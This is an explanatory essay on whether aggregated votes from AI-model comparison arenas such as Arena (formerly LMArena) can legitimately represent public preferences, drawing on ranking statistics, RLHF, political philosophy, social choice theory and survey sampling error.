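# Whether aggregated arena votes can legitimately represent collective human preferences

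## How an arena collects votes and turns them into a ranking

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website where people compare AI models by voting on their answers. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two models whose names the site hides, and picks the better answer. The company that runs the site adds up these choices and publishes rankings of chatbots, coding tools, image generators and other AI systems. Other sites work the same way, and the general term for them is "arena", in lowercase.

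In 2025 LMArena, as Arena was then called, told its users that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company passes some of its users' feedback to developers to help them build better models. Votes can therefore affect people who use these models but have never heard of Arena. This raises an old question in political theory about when the combined choices of some people represent what a whole public wants.

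### One battle, step by step

A battle is a single comparison, with one prompt (the text a user types), two answers and one vote. For example, a visitor who wants a polite letter to her landlord about a broken boiler types that request into an empty box. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founders' paper on their system, explains that they offer no ready-made prompts because they want the variety of requests people bring to a chatbot in ordinary life.

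The platform then picks two models, without the visitor's input, and shows their letters side by side as Model A and Model B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), it also shifts the odds of each pairing as it adds and retires models. If neither letter is clearly better, the visitor can ask for changes, and the same two models will answer again. She then votes for one of the letters, declares a tie or rejects both as bad. The models' names appear only after she votes. If she keeps chatting, the site brings in two new models, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes.

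Hiding the models' names matters because a voter who knew that a famous company made one of them might favour it for that reason. A model's replies can reveal its identity, so Chiang and colleagues filtered out conversations that contained words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic".

Only votes from these anonymous battles enter the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. In a second mode, users choose two models by name and vote on them, and in a third, they chat with one model and don't vote. The company keeps the data from these two modes for research. People may vote in as many battles as they like, so the ranking counts battles rather than people. Developers also enter unreleased models in battles under codenames to see how the public responds to them.

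### From votes to scores

A pile of battles is not yet a ranking. Each model has met only some of the others, and a plain win percentage would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena deals with this through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives every AI model a single score and predicts each battle from the difference between two scores:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

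Here s_i and s_j are the scores of models i and j, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, the formula gives one half. As s_i rises further above s_j, model i's expected share of wins approaches 1 but never reaches it. The formula depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the expected shares.

A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. An upset changes the scores more than an expected win, which barely affects them. Chiang and colleagues give each battle a weight that depends on how often the platform shows that pair, so that frequent pairings do not dominate the result. They set out the mathematics for clear wins and note that it extends to ties. In its current rankings, Arena adds terms to the formula to account for an answer's style, as distinct from its content.

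The raw scores are small numbers, and Arena publishes them on a larger scale like the one used in chess, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 100-point lead corresponds to a raw gap of about 0.576, which gives an expected win rate of 1/(1 + exp(−0.576)), or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives about 76%, and a 10-point lead gives 51.4%, barely better than chance. Two models can therefore rank differently even though most users would struggle to tell them apart.

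The win rates that Chiang and colleagues published for early 2024 show how scores from two matchups can predict a third. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, beat an older version of GPT-4 in 68% of their 2,564 battles, which corresponds to a lead of about 131 points. The older GPT-4 beat Anthropic's Claude 2.1 in 59% of 2,227 battles, a lead of about 63 points. Adding the two leads puts GPT-4-Turbo 194 points ahead of Claude 2.1, for a predicted win rate of 75%. It won 76% of their 3,053 battles. The same method was less accurate for Mistral Medium, a French model. It came out level with the older GPT-4, so it should have beaten Claude 2.1 about 59% of the time, but it won only half of their 382 battles. Chance may explain part of that gap, and the assumption that one number can describe a model may explain some of the rest.

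Because the votes are a sample, every score has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues rank a model by counting the rivals whose entire margin lies above its own, and adding one. Models with overlapping margins can therefore share a place. To shrink the margins faster, the researchers assigned more battles to the pairs where an extra vote would reduce uncertainty most. In a test on simulated votes, this method estimated win rates as precisely with 4,400 votes as random pairing did with 6,800.

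### From a Berkeley project to a company

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and went online in April 2023. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. The conversations covered over 100 languages, but 77% were in English. In April 2025, the founders turned the project into a company, LMArena, which promised to stay neutral. According to Arena, the vote count had just passed three million. The company earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. It dropped the "LM" from its name in January 2026, when it reported more than five million monthly users in 150 countries.

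In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's co-founder and chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations produce no vote. Angelopoulos does not separate votes in anonymous battles from votes on named models, so the number that feeds the rankings may be smaller. By October the company was claiming tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on its latest funding round.

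### The founders' case for votes

The case for arena voting rests on the weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks, which are mostly fixed sets of test questions with known answers. The questions can leak into training data, so a model may score well because it has seen them before. Many requests, such as one for a tactful letter, also have no single correct answer to check against. Arena's prompts are new and come from users with their own purposes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) sorted a collection of these prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest of which held only about 1% of the prompts. The paper favors comparisons over scores out of ten because a large crowd cannot easily share one scoring scale, whereas nearly anyone can pick the better of two answers.

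The founders also appeal to openness. The site is free, and LMArena argued in 2025 that human preferences are subjective, diverse and complex, and that everyone should therefore be able to contribute to AI progress. On a poster for the 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Arena's thesis, stated in *Careers*, is that to align AI with human value, one must "directly measure its impact on people in the real world". These arguments have some merit, because a test without user input can miss what users care about, and blind comparison removes at least one obvious source of bias.

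The founders checked the quality of the votes in the 2024 paper. The models they used are long out of date, but people still cite the result. The researchers drew 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, serving as experts, judged the same answers without seeing the models' names. They looked up facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes over each battle. The crowd's votes matched an expert's in 72.8% to 83.1% of cases. The experts matched each other in 89.8% of the battles against Llama and 79.4% of those against GPT-3.5. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concludes that the votes were of decent quality.

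These percentages need careful interpretation because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever was judging. Against Llama, the crowd preferred it 81.2% of the time and one of the experts preferred it 89.4% of the time. Two people voting at random at those rates would agree in about 75% of battles, while that expert and the crowd actually agreed in 72.8%. For the other three pairings of crowd and expert, the same calculation gives chance agreement of 67% to 73%, against actual agreement of 74% to 83%. The calculation is rough because it ignores ties, but it means the check provides little evidence that individual votes are sound.

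The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was better overall, but the crowd gave it a smaller lead, with win rates 6 to 13 percentage points below the experts'. That agreement is good enough for ranking two models that far apart. It is much less clear whether crowd votes can rank models only a few points apart, where a blind spot shared by voters could decide the order.

### How human choices train a model

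So far the votes only describe models. They can also become a training target, meaning a signal that developers optimize a model to score well on. The usual route goes through a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers gather many prompts, each with two answers and a human choice between them. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a number, r. Training adjusts it until the answers that people chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The formula is usually Bradley–Terry again:

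P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)))

The scores now apply to single answers instead of whole AI models, so a reward model can grade an answer no human has ever seen. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model grades them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (a method of training by trial and reward) adjusts the chatbot to make the kinds of answer with high grades more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point, because the grades become unreliable for answers unlike those that people compared. Nobody needs to vote during this stage, but people's earlier choices, including any mistakes, still affect every grade the reward model gives.

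In October 2026, Arena reported a method for training image generators on five million of its users' votes, combined with rewards for meeting written criteria. After Arena trained FLUX.2-dev this way, the model rose to second place in Arena's live text-to-image ranking. Arena votes were therefore used both to train the model and to rank it. Developers can also try to raise their scores in a simpler way, by entering several versions of a model and releasing the one that does best.

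Angelopoulos describes this influence in political terms. In his June letter, he told users that by voting they are "guiding AI towards your values", and he likened taking part to democracy, "because voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". The statistics alone cannot support that claim. A Bradley–Terry score may predict quite accurately how the next visitors will vote, which makes it useful to a developer who wants to know which of two models Arena's users like better. But a measurement of what some people chose does not by itself establish the collective preference of everyone the trained model will affect, or entitle anyone to train on those choices in the public's name.

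## What it would take for votes to represent a public

People who cite arena votes may be making any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that the votes describe what these particular voters chose. The second is that the votes estimate what people in general prefer. The third is that the votes justify a developer in building models to fit those preferences, including models for people who never voted. Angelopoulos makes the third kind of claim when he likens voting on Arena to democracy.

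### From a record of choices to a justification

An arena might show 10,000 visitors two answers to the question of whether abortion is wrong, one that takes a side and one that explains the main positions and leaves the judgment to the reader. If 64% of the visitors prefer the answer that takes a side, that figure records exactly what they chose, and it should predict the choices of similar visitors to within a percentage point or two.

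Now suppose that 80% of the visitors are under 40, compared with half of all adults. Suppose also that 75% of the younger visitors but only 20% of the older ones preferred the answer that takes a side. If other adults share the tastes of visitors their own age, only 47.5% of the public prefers that answer. Another million votes from the same crowd would not correct the error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise argues that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group optimizes an implicit rule for combining preferences, "not society's preferences".

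Even if a perfect survey showed that 64% of all adults preferred the answer that takes a side, the developer would still need an argument that a majority's taste in answers should settle how the model treats everybody. Those adults may have preferred the answer because it was clearer, or because it agreed with them. They would not have been asked whether a company should build an assistant that takes sides on abortion with everyone who raises the subject, and nobody would have given the other 36% a reason to accept one.

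Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a related distinction between three roles for annotators. Annotators are the people who compare answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that relies on a reward model. They can extend the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. They can supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they can have authority, meaning the designers have reason to follow the annotators' choice because of who the annotators are, even if the designers think it mistaken.

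OpenAI's researchers took the first approach with InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators. Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and that the developer probably also has to consent to be bound by their choices. Arena's visitors select themselves, and developers remain free to ignore their votes. Coyne also warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping much of the control. The company then seems to share the blame for harm for which it is still mostly responsible. The same could happen when a company appeals to millions of arena voters.

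### What makes a collective decision legitimate

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two meanings of legitimacy. For the sociologist Max Weber, a government is legitimate if people believe that it is. Most philosophers treat legitimacy as a standard that a government can fail to meet even if people believe it is legitimate. Similarly, millions of people may trust a ranking without good reason.

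Legitimacy also differs from being right. John Rawls held that an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should follow, adds that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms, so a democratic process can produce a bad norm.

One family of theories grounds legitimacy in an equal say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* describes Thomas Christiano's version. Everyone's interests matter equally, but people understand their own interests poorly and other people's worse, and they need to be able to see that others treat them as equals. When they disagree about how to run a society they share, giving each person an equal say is the only method that meets this need. On this argument, a majority also may not vote away a minority's democratic or basic civil rights, because doing so would destroy the equality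 that gives the majority's vote its authority.

David Estlund, in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997), objects that fairness alone is not enough to justify a decision. If two groups want different laws, a coin flip is perfectly fair to both, but it gives the losers no strong moral reason to obey. Estlund concludes that part of a vote's authority comes from its tendency to reach good decisions. He asks for a fair procedure that is better than chance, and better than any alternative, at finding good answers, judged in terms that all reasonable citizens can accept. A decision made this way can be legitimate even when it is wrong. Defenders of equal say can answer that a vote, unlike a coin flip, gives people a say and treats each person's judgment as something that counts.

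Large votes sometimes find good answers, for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that each voter, independently, is more likely than not to pick it. As the number of voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97%, which would take nearly 30,000 voters.) But if each voter is right only 49% of the time, a majority of 10,000 is right about 2% of the time. A huge number of votes is therefore reassuring only where voters tend to be right, and the theorem doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer.

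Jürgen Habermas and Joshua Cohen tie legitimacy to the discussion that comes before a vote. For Habermas, a law is legitimate only if it can win the assent of all citizens through properly organized public discussion. In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Cohen asks whether free and equal people who reasoned together could agree to the outcome. On both views, people owe one another reasons, and their preferences may change during the discussion.

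All of these philosophers have to explain why people who disagree with a decision should accept it. Estlund answers that a decision's supporters must be able to defend it on grounds that no reasonable citizen could reject. Critics reply that full agreement is unlikely in any diverse society, however long people talk. A more modest hope is that people can accept a procedure while disliking its result, if they had an equal chance to influence the result and do not lose every time.

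### Five requirements

These theories suggest five requirements for votes meant to represent the public. No single theory includes all five, and a philosopher who cares only about fair procedure would give some of them little weight.

| Requirement | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion on equal terms | Everyone whose interests are seriously at stake has a real chance to be heard, and nobody counts for more without a good public reason. | Compare the voters with the affected population, and work out how much each person and group contributes to the result. |
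| Considered judgment | Voters have enough information and time to form a view they would stand by. | Give a sample of voters the relevant facts, opposing arguments and more time, then count how many change their choice. |
| Fair aggregation | The counting rule is even-handed, and arbitrary details do not decide the result. | Recount the votes under other reasonable rules and with different options included, and check whether the same group keeps losing. |
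| Publicity and accountability | People can see how the organizers collect, count and use votes, and someone has to answer for mistakes. | Have outsiders reproduce the result, and check whether a well-founded complaint leads to a correction. |
| A scope that the votes can authorize | Voters answered the same question that the developer is deciding, and it is one that a vote may settle. | Compare what voters saw with what the developer does with their votes, and look for questions of fact or basic rights. |

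Inclusion follows from Christiano's argument, but it is hard to say whom a decision affects. The popular principle that everyone affected should have a say is absurd if taken literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that buying a candy bar could count as affecting poor people in South Asia, because the buyer could have sent them the money. The table therefore uses a narrower standard of serious interests. For an AI model, this still covers more than its users. For example, a patient has a stake in the model her doctor consults, even if she never uses it herself.

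Considered judgment matters to Habermas and Cohen because they expect discussion to improve people's views, and to Estlund because a vote by confused people may do no better than chance. Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, adds that people's wants can depend on what they think they can get. He cites the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Someone who has only used chatbots that flatter her may likewise come to prefer flattery.

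Fair aggregation partly means giving people an equal say, but a group with equal votes can still lose every time. The publicity requirement comes from Christiano's point that people need to see that they count equally, which they cannot do if a company keeps the counting private. The accountability requirement is a response to Coyne's worry about responsibility.

The scope requirement reflects the limits of majority rule and the difference between choosing something and authorizing it. The visitor who picked the better of two letters about a broken boiler gave her opinion of those letters, and she did not agree to anything about how chatbots should discuss abortion, even if a developer later trains a model on her vote.

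### Why not treat an arena like a taste test?

A company might reply that these requirements are excessive. A soft-drink maker gives shoppers two unmarked cups, counts which one they prefer and changes its recipe. It does not invite the whole nation, let the tasters debate or answer to them afterwards, yet it wrongs nobody, because people who dislike the new drink can buy another brand. Arena visitors also compare two products without seeing the labels, developers learn which one they prefer, and anyone who dislikes a model can switch to a rival. On this view, an arena is part of a market, and applying the theory of elections to it mistakenly treats customers as citizens.

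This is correct for many uses of arena votes. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why the freedom to leave matters. They imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its user can complain, but she isn't being coerced as long as she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself. A supermarket that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers either.

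If that assistant becomes the standard way to shop, however, she can no longer buy meat without great trouble, and the people who set its rules have a power over her that they need to justify. Steingrüber and Baum do not conclude that only a vote could justify it. Keeping several differently designed assistants available might remove the coercion altogether. But if rival developers all train on votes from the same arena, their models may grow more alike, and switching will help her less.

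The comparison with a taste test also assumes that a choice affects only the person who makes it. Elster accepts "consumer sovereignty", the idea that buyers' choices should decide what they get, only to the extent that a choice affects the buyer alone. Political choices affect other people too, and those people can object to living under the results of spiteful or thoughtless preferences. Some preferences about AI are explicitly about other people, such as not wanting them to see bomb-making instructions. *Aggregation*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, gives this example and calls such preferences "nosy". A voter who thinks only of herself also affects others once a developer trains a model on her choice.

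But demanding full democratic procedures for every use of votes would be a mistake. Saunders (2012), in *Democratic Politics between the Market and the Forum*, notes that high ideals of public-spirited voting invite charges of utopianism. Elster himself warns that if taking part requires a lot of time and effort, mostly privileged people will do it. The five requirements can therefore be loose when votes help buyers choose a product, but they should be strict when votes shape how a widely used model treats contested questions.

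### Three uses of the same kind of vote

A software firm's use of an arena ranking to pick a coding assistant is close to the taste test. The firm bears most of the consequences, can try the tool on its own code and can change its mind next month. It needs an honest record of what voters chose, from voters whose work resembles its own. A representative sample of the public would be less useful than a crowd of experienced programmers. Publicity still matters, because a buyer cannot judge a ranking without knowing how the organizers produced it. If the firm writes software for hospitals, patients also have a stake, so it needs security tests, which a popularity ranking cannot replace.

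A model's default answer length affects all of its users. If arena voters like long answers more than most users do, a developer that follows their votes will annoy the majority while believing it has pleased them. The developer therefore needs evidence about its actual users, including those with particular needs, such as people who use screen readers, but it doesn't need a public debate about paragraph length. Coyne argues that developers may largely decide style themselves, because no style is objectively correct and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products address people. Users can also easily override a poor default by asking for a shorter answer.

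How a widely used model handles abortion is a much harder case. Reasonable people disagree deeply, and the developer's decision affects people on every side, so all five requirements apply in full. Coyne recommends that developers let a representative group make binding decisions on politically controversial questions like this. Arena voters are not such a group, since they are anonymous visitors who each compare two answers in private.

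A representative group would also face difficulties. Steingrüber and Baum point out that any democratic procedure rests on values, such as equality, that some people may reasonably reject. They also worry that what everyone can agree on may be too little to guide a model. For instance, a group might agree that a chatbot should never insult a woman who is considering an abortion, but agree on little else.

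Medical risk involves two kinds of question. One is factual, such as whether a dose of a drug is safe, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people believe it. Coyne would have developers treat annotators' judgments on such questions as evidence and select annotators for their expertise. If most voters misjudge the dose, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a larger crowd is even more likely to choose the wrong answer.

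How cautious the model should be is partly a question of values. A model that sends everyone with mild chest pain to the emergency room will miss few heart attacks, but will also frighten many healthy people and cost them money. The public can reasonably help decide how to balance those harms, once doctors have explained how likely each one is. A single vote for the better answer mixes the medical facts with the value judgment, and a developer cannot separate them afterwards. Coyne's main recommendation is to collect the two kinds of judgment separately, with different people and instructions for each.

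### The case for using social choice theory

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers are already making collective choices without admitting it. When a developer trains one reward model on the choices of people who disagree, the training process combines their preferences by some rule that nobody has picked or defended. The paper proposes making that rule explicit by using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective choice.

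Conitzer and colleagues expect a system that takes in more people's views to be fairer, more accurate about facts, and more widely accepted. They expect it to be more accurate because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. This also assumes, as Condorcet's theorem does, that voters tend to be right. Wider acceptance is useful, but on its own it is only legitimacy in Weber's sense.

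The paper then works through the choices a developer faces, starting with who gives the input. Ideally, it would come from everyone the system will affect, with others speaking for small children and animals. Asking everyone is rarely possible, so a developer could choose a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. In practice, developers had mostly hired workers through services such as Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

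Another choice is the form of the input, which Conitzer and colleagues want to be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable for training. Sorting answers alphabetically would be easy and produce tidy data, but it would reveal nothing about what people value. Open-ended comments are natural and informative but were hard to train on in 2024. An Arena vote is easy to give and easy to use, but it is unclear how much it reveals about people's values. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose among several forms, including rankings, ratings, written comments and judgments on whole conversations or general principles.

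Developers must also decide how to combine the input. In one example from the paper, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so whoever picks a rule has to defend the choice.

The paper sketches two ways to build such a rule into training. In the first, several people rank the same set of answers, and an explicit voting rule merges their rankings into one before the reward model learns from it. In the second, developers train a model to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, then simulate and combine the ratings of a group that resembles the affected population. Outsiders could check the first method fairly easily, but an arena could not use it without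 changing its design, because each battle has only one voter. The second method could cover many more people, but it would rely on guesses about what they would have said.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that developers still rarely use social choice methods in RLHF. In one research example, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, the selection of participants by lottery, to choose or weight people's feedback before training.

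Conitzer and colleagues do not assume that the rules of democratic elections carry over to AI, and they leave open, for example, whether experienced evaluators should count for more than others. Steingrüber and Baum add that RLHF is a technique for putting norms into a model, and that someone still has to decide where those norms should come from. A developer could therefore adopt an excellent counting rule and still count the wrong people's votes, or use the votes to settle a question the voters never meant to answer.

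## Who casts the votes

Checking whether an arena includes people on equal terms requires comparing its voters with the people the resulting models affect. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for Arena. Its FAQ describes a diverse global community of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no figures for any group.

### What outsiders can learn about the voters

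The best public evidence is a collection of about 140,000 conversations that LMArena released in 2025. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the prompts came in more than 100 languages and that slightly more than half were in English. English accounted for 77% of conversations in the founders' 2024 paper, so the site's audience seems to have become more international. About 26% of the newer prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% math.

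A prompt is weak evidence about the person who typed it. Someone who writes in English may live in Ohio, Lagos or Manila, and a coding question may come from a professional engineer or a teenager doing homework. The released records include the conversation, the models, the vote, and labels for topic and language, but not the voter's country, age or occupation.

Arena publishes rankings for different occupations, but according to its help pages, it bases them on the prompts associated with each occupation. A legal ranking therefore shows which models did well on legal questions, regardless of who asked them.

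*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) studied Scale Showdown, an arena that the data company Scale AI runs inside a chat application for its own contributors. Scale has their résumés, so the researchers could match prompts to professions. Legal and policy professionals wrote only 3.7% of the legal questions, and health professionals wrote 11% of the health questions. If Arena's visitors are similar, a legal ranking there mostly reflects what laypeople thought of the answers, which can be very different from what lawyers think.

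People in different professions also vote differently. Across 108,176 battle prompts, a voter's profession helped predict which model would win, even after the researchers accounted for the topic. On coding tasks, for example, software engineers rated Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did. With so many battles, the statistical test could detect even a small effect, so profession may matter only slightly.

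### One visitor, many votes

Including people equally also means that nobody counts for more without a good reason. Arena tells visitors they can vote as often as they like. In LMArena's 2025 data, where a session is a single continuous conversation, the longest session contains 118 votes. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, so the other 30% came from people who had already voted in the same conversation.

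LMArena counted each session only once when it worked out the shares of topics and languages, so that busy sessions would not dominate, but it counts every vote in the scores. Google's Gemini models all scored lower when LMArena included later votes than when it used first votes alone, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. The cause may be the conversations rather than the voters, because a model that enters a conversation late has to continue from another model's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, dropped much less when the previous answer came from another Gemini model.

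One person can also account for several sessions, since the same visitor can return the next day. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the public data and notes that nothing in them identifies the voter, so two conflicting votes could come from two people who disagreed or from one person who was inconsistent.

3D Arena, a smaller site where people compare AI-generated three-dimensional objects, requires voters to log in, so its votes can be counted by user. In *3D Arena*, Ebert (2025) counted 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. The median user cast 8 votes, and 3.7% cast more than 50. Ebert concludes that the site has broad engagement and does not depend on a few "super voters".

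A small group may have cast a large share of the votes. That 3.7% is about 300 people, and since each of them cast at least 51 votes, together they cast at least 12% of the total. The published figures are consistent with a share as high as 65%. If the people with 1 to 10 votes averaged 5, and those with 11 to 50 averaged 20, the 300 heaviest voters cast about a third of all votes.

Frequent voters may well be better judges, because they have seen more answers. But site operators who give them more influence for this reason should say so and show that frequent voters do judge better. Otherwise, operators could divide the weight of each vote by the number of votes that person cast, so that everyone has a total weight of one. This requires identifying which votes came from the same person. Compulsory accounts would help, but would also drive away some casual visitors.

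### Why ten million votes can be worth a hundred

Arena tells its users, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." This is mostly correct about reliability, because extra votes reduce random error. But more voting does not necessarily make the leaderboard more representative, because people decide for themselves whether to take part, and this self-selection causes a different kind of error.

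Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expressed that error as an identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the difference between the average opinion of those who vote and the average opinion of the whole population. Here f is the share of the population that votes, σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much opinions vary, and ρ is the correlation between voting and holding a particular opinion. If people on both sides of a question are equally likely to vote, ρ is zero and so is the error. A Stockholm University seminar notice calls the three factors data quality (ρ), data quantity (the square root term) and problem difficulty (σ).

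Meng's identity can be derived by assigning each person in the population a 1 if they vote and a 0 if they don't. The voters' average opinion minus everyone's average opinion equals the covariance between these numbers and people's opinions, divided by f, the fraction who vote. The covariance is the correlation ρ multiplied by two standard deviations, which are σ for the opinions and √(f(1 − f)) for the ones and zeros. Dividing ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ by f gives the identity. Because this is arithmetic, it holds whatever people's reasons for voting are.

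Suppose that 10 million people out of a population of one billion each vote once on which of two models is better. Then f is 0.01, and the square root is about 9.95. If the population is split 50–50, σ is 0.5, and with a correlation of only 0.01, the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 0.05. The vote would come out at about 55% to 45%.

A simple random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 when n is 100, so the 10 million votes are about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people. *Missing data as data* gives a general approximation for this effective sample size, f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ², which yields 101 here.

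In this example, a correlation of 0.01 means that 1.1% of one model's supporters vote and 0.9% of the other's do. Differences this small are probably common on a website that people visit because they are curious about AI. A random sample from a billion people would typically have a correlation of about 0.00003, some 300 times smaller.

If the site grows tenfold and attracts 11% of one side and 9% of the other, the result is still 55% to 45%. The usual 95% margin of error, which assumes a random sample, shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01 percentage points, so the site would report the same wrong answer with more confidence. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

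If a model's measured win rate against an equal rival is 55% instead of 50%, it appears about 35 points ahead on Arena's scale. Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026, so an error of this size could move a model past many of its rivals.

Real surveys have gone wrong in this way. Meng calculated from data on the 2016 US presidential election that reports from about 1% of eligible voters on whether they supported Donald Trump were no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people, which is 99.98% smaller. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a more carefully designed survey with 2,700.

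Nobody knows the correlation for Arena, because measuring it requires knowing what non-voters would prefer, so none of this shows that Arena's rankings are off by five points. Self-selection distorts the result only where voters and non-voters prefer different answers, and the correlation may be close to zero for some comparisons. For example, if one answer to a coding question works and the other crashes, enthusiasts and everyone else will probably choose the one that works.

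### Do different people prefer different answers?

For a long time, developers could not answer this question from their training data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that HH, a dataset of human choices that Anthropic released in 2022, contains 169,352 comparisons by just 115 people. An arena with tens of thousands of visitors is a big improvement on that, even if it is unrepresentative. PRISM, released in 2024, was an early attempt to recruit a broader group and record who they were. It has 1,500 annotators and 27,172 comparisons, but 99% of the comparisons are in English.

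A much larger test came from HUMAINE, an arena run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports that 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same three or more messages to two anonymous models, then picked an overall winner or declared a tie.

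Prolific recruited people from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country. The researchers then fitted an extended Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a general score plus an adjustment for each group that likes it more or less than average. To estimate the whole population's preferences, they weighted these adjustments by each group's share in the census.

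Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Older people also declared ties more often, 12.5% of the time against 9.7% for the youngest group.

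Ranks can exaggerate differences, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly identical scores and a tiny change could move them several places. But this affects all three kinds of group, so it doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity. First place was fairly robust. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with a probability of 95.6%, and it led among older people in both countries. An arena of young voters might therefore still have identified the best-liked model, but ranked the others in the wrong order for older people.

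In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues did not divide participants by sex, education or income, and they covered only two rich countries. Their statistical model adds up separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a taste found only among, say, young conservatives. The participants had chosen to join Prolific, and the researchers work for a company that sells access to such people. Still, the project shows that an arena can record who its voters are. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), the HUMAINE leaderboard has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, each with the voter's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation.

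Arena's own data allow a cruder comparison by language. When Moondra and colleagues ranked models separately for each language family, the overall top five moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok 4 fell to last of 52 models among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Caution is warranted because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models reliably. A model may also write worse Arabic than English, so its rank could differ between the two languages even if their speakers have the same tastes.

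Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, avoided that problem by writing the answers themselves. For each of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, they prepared two answers that leaned toward opposite sides of a known divide in values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, and a third that was balanced. A fourth came straight from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. The polling company YouGov then showed professional translations to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts and picked a favorite answer to each.

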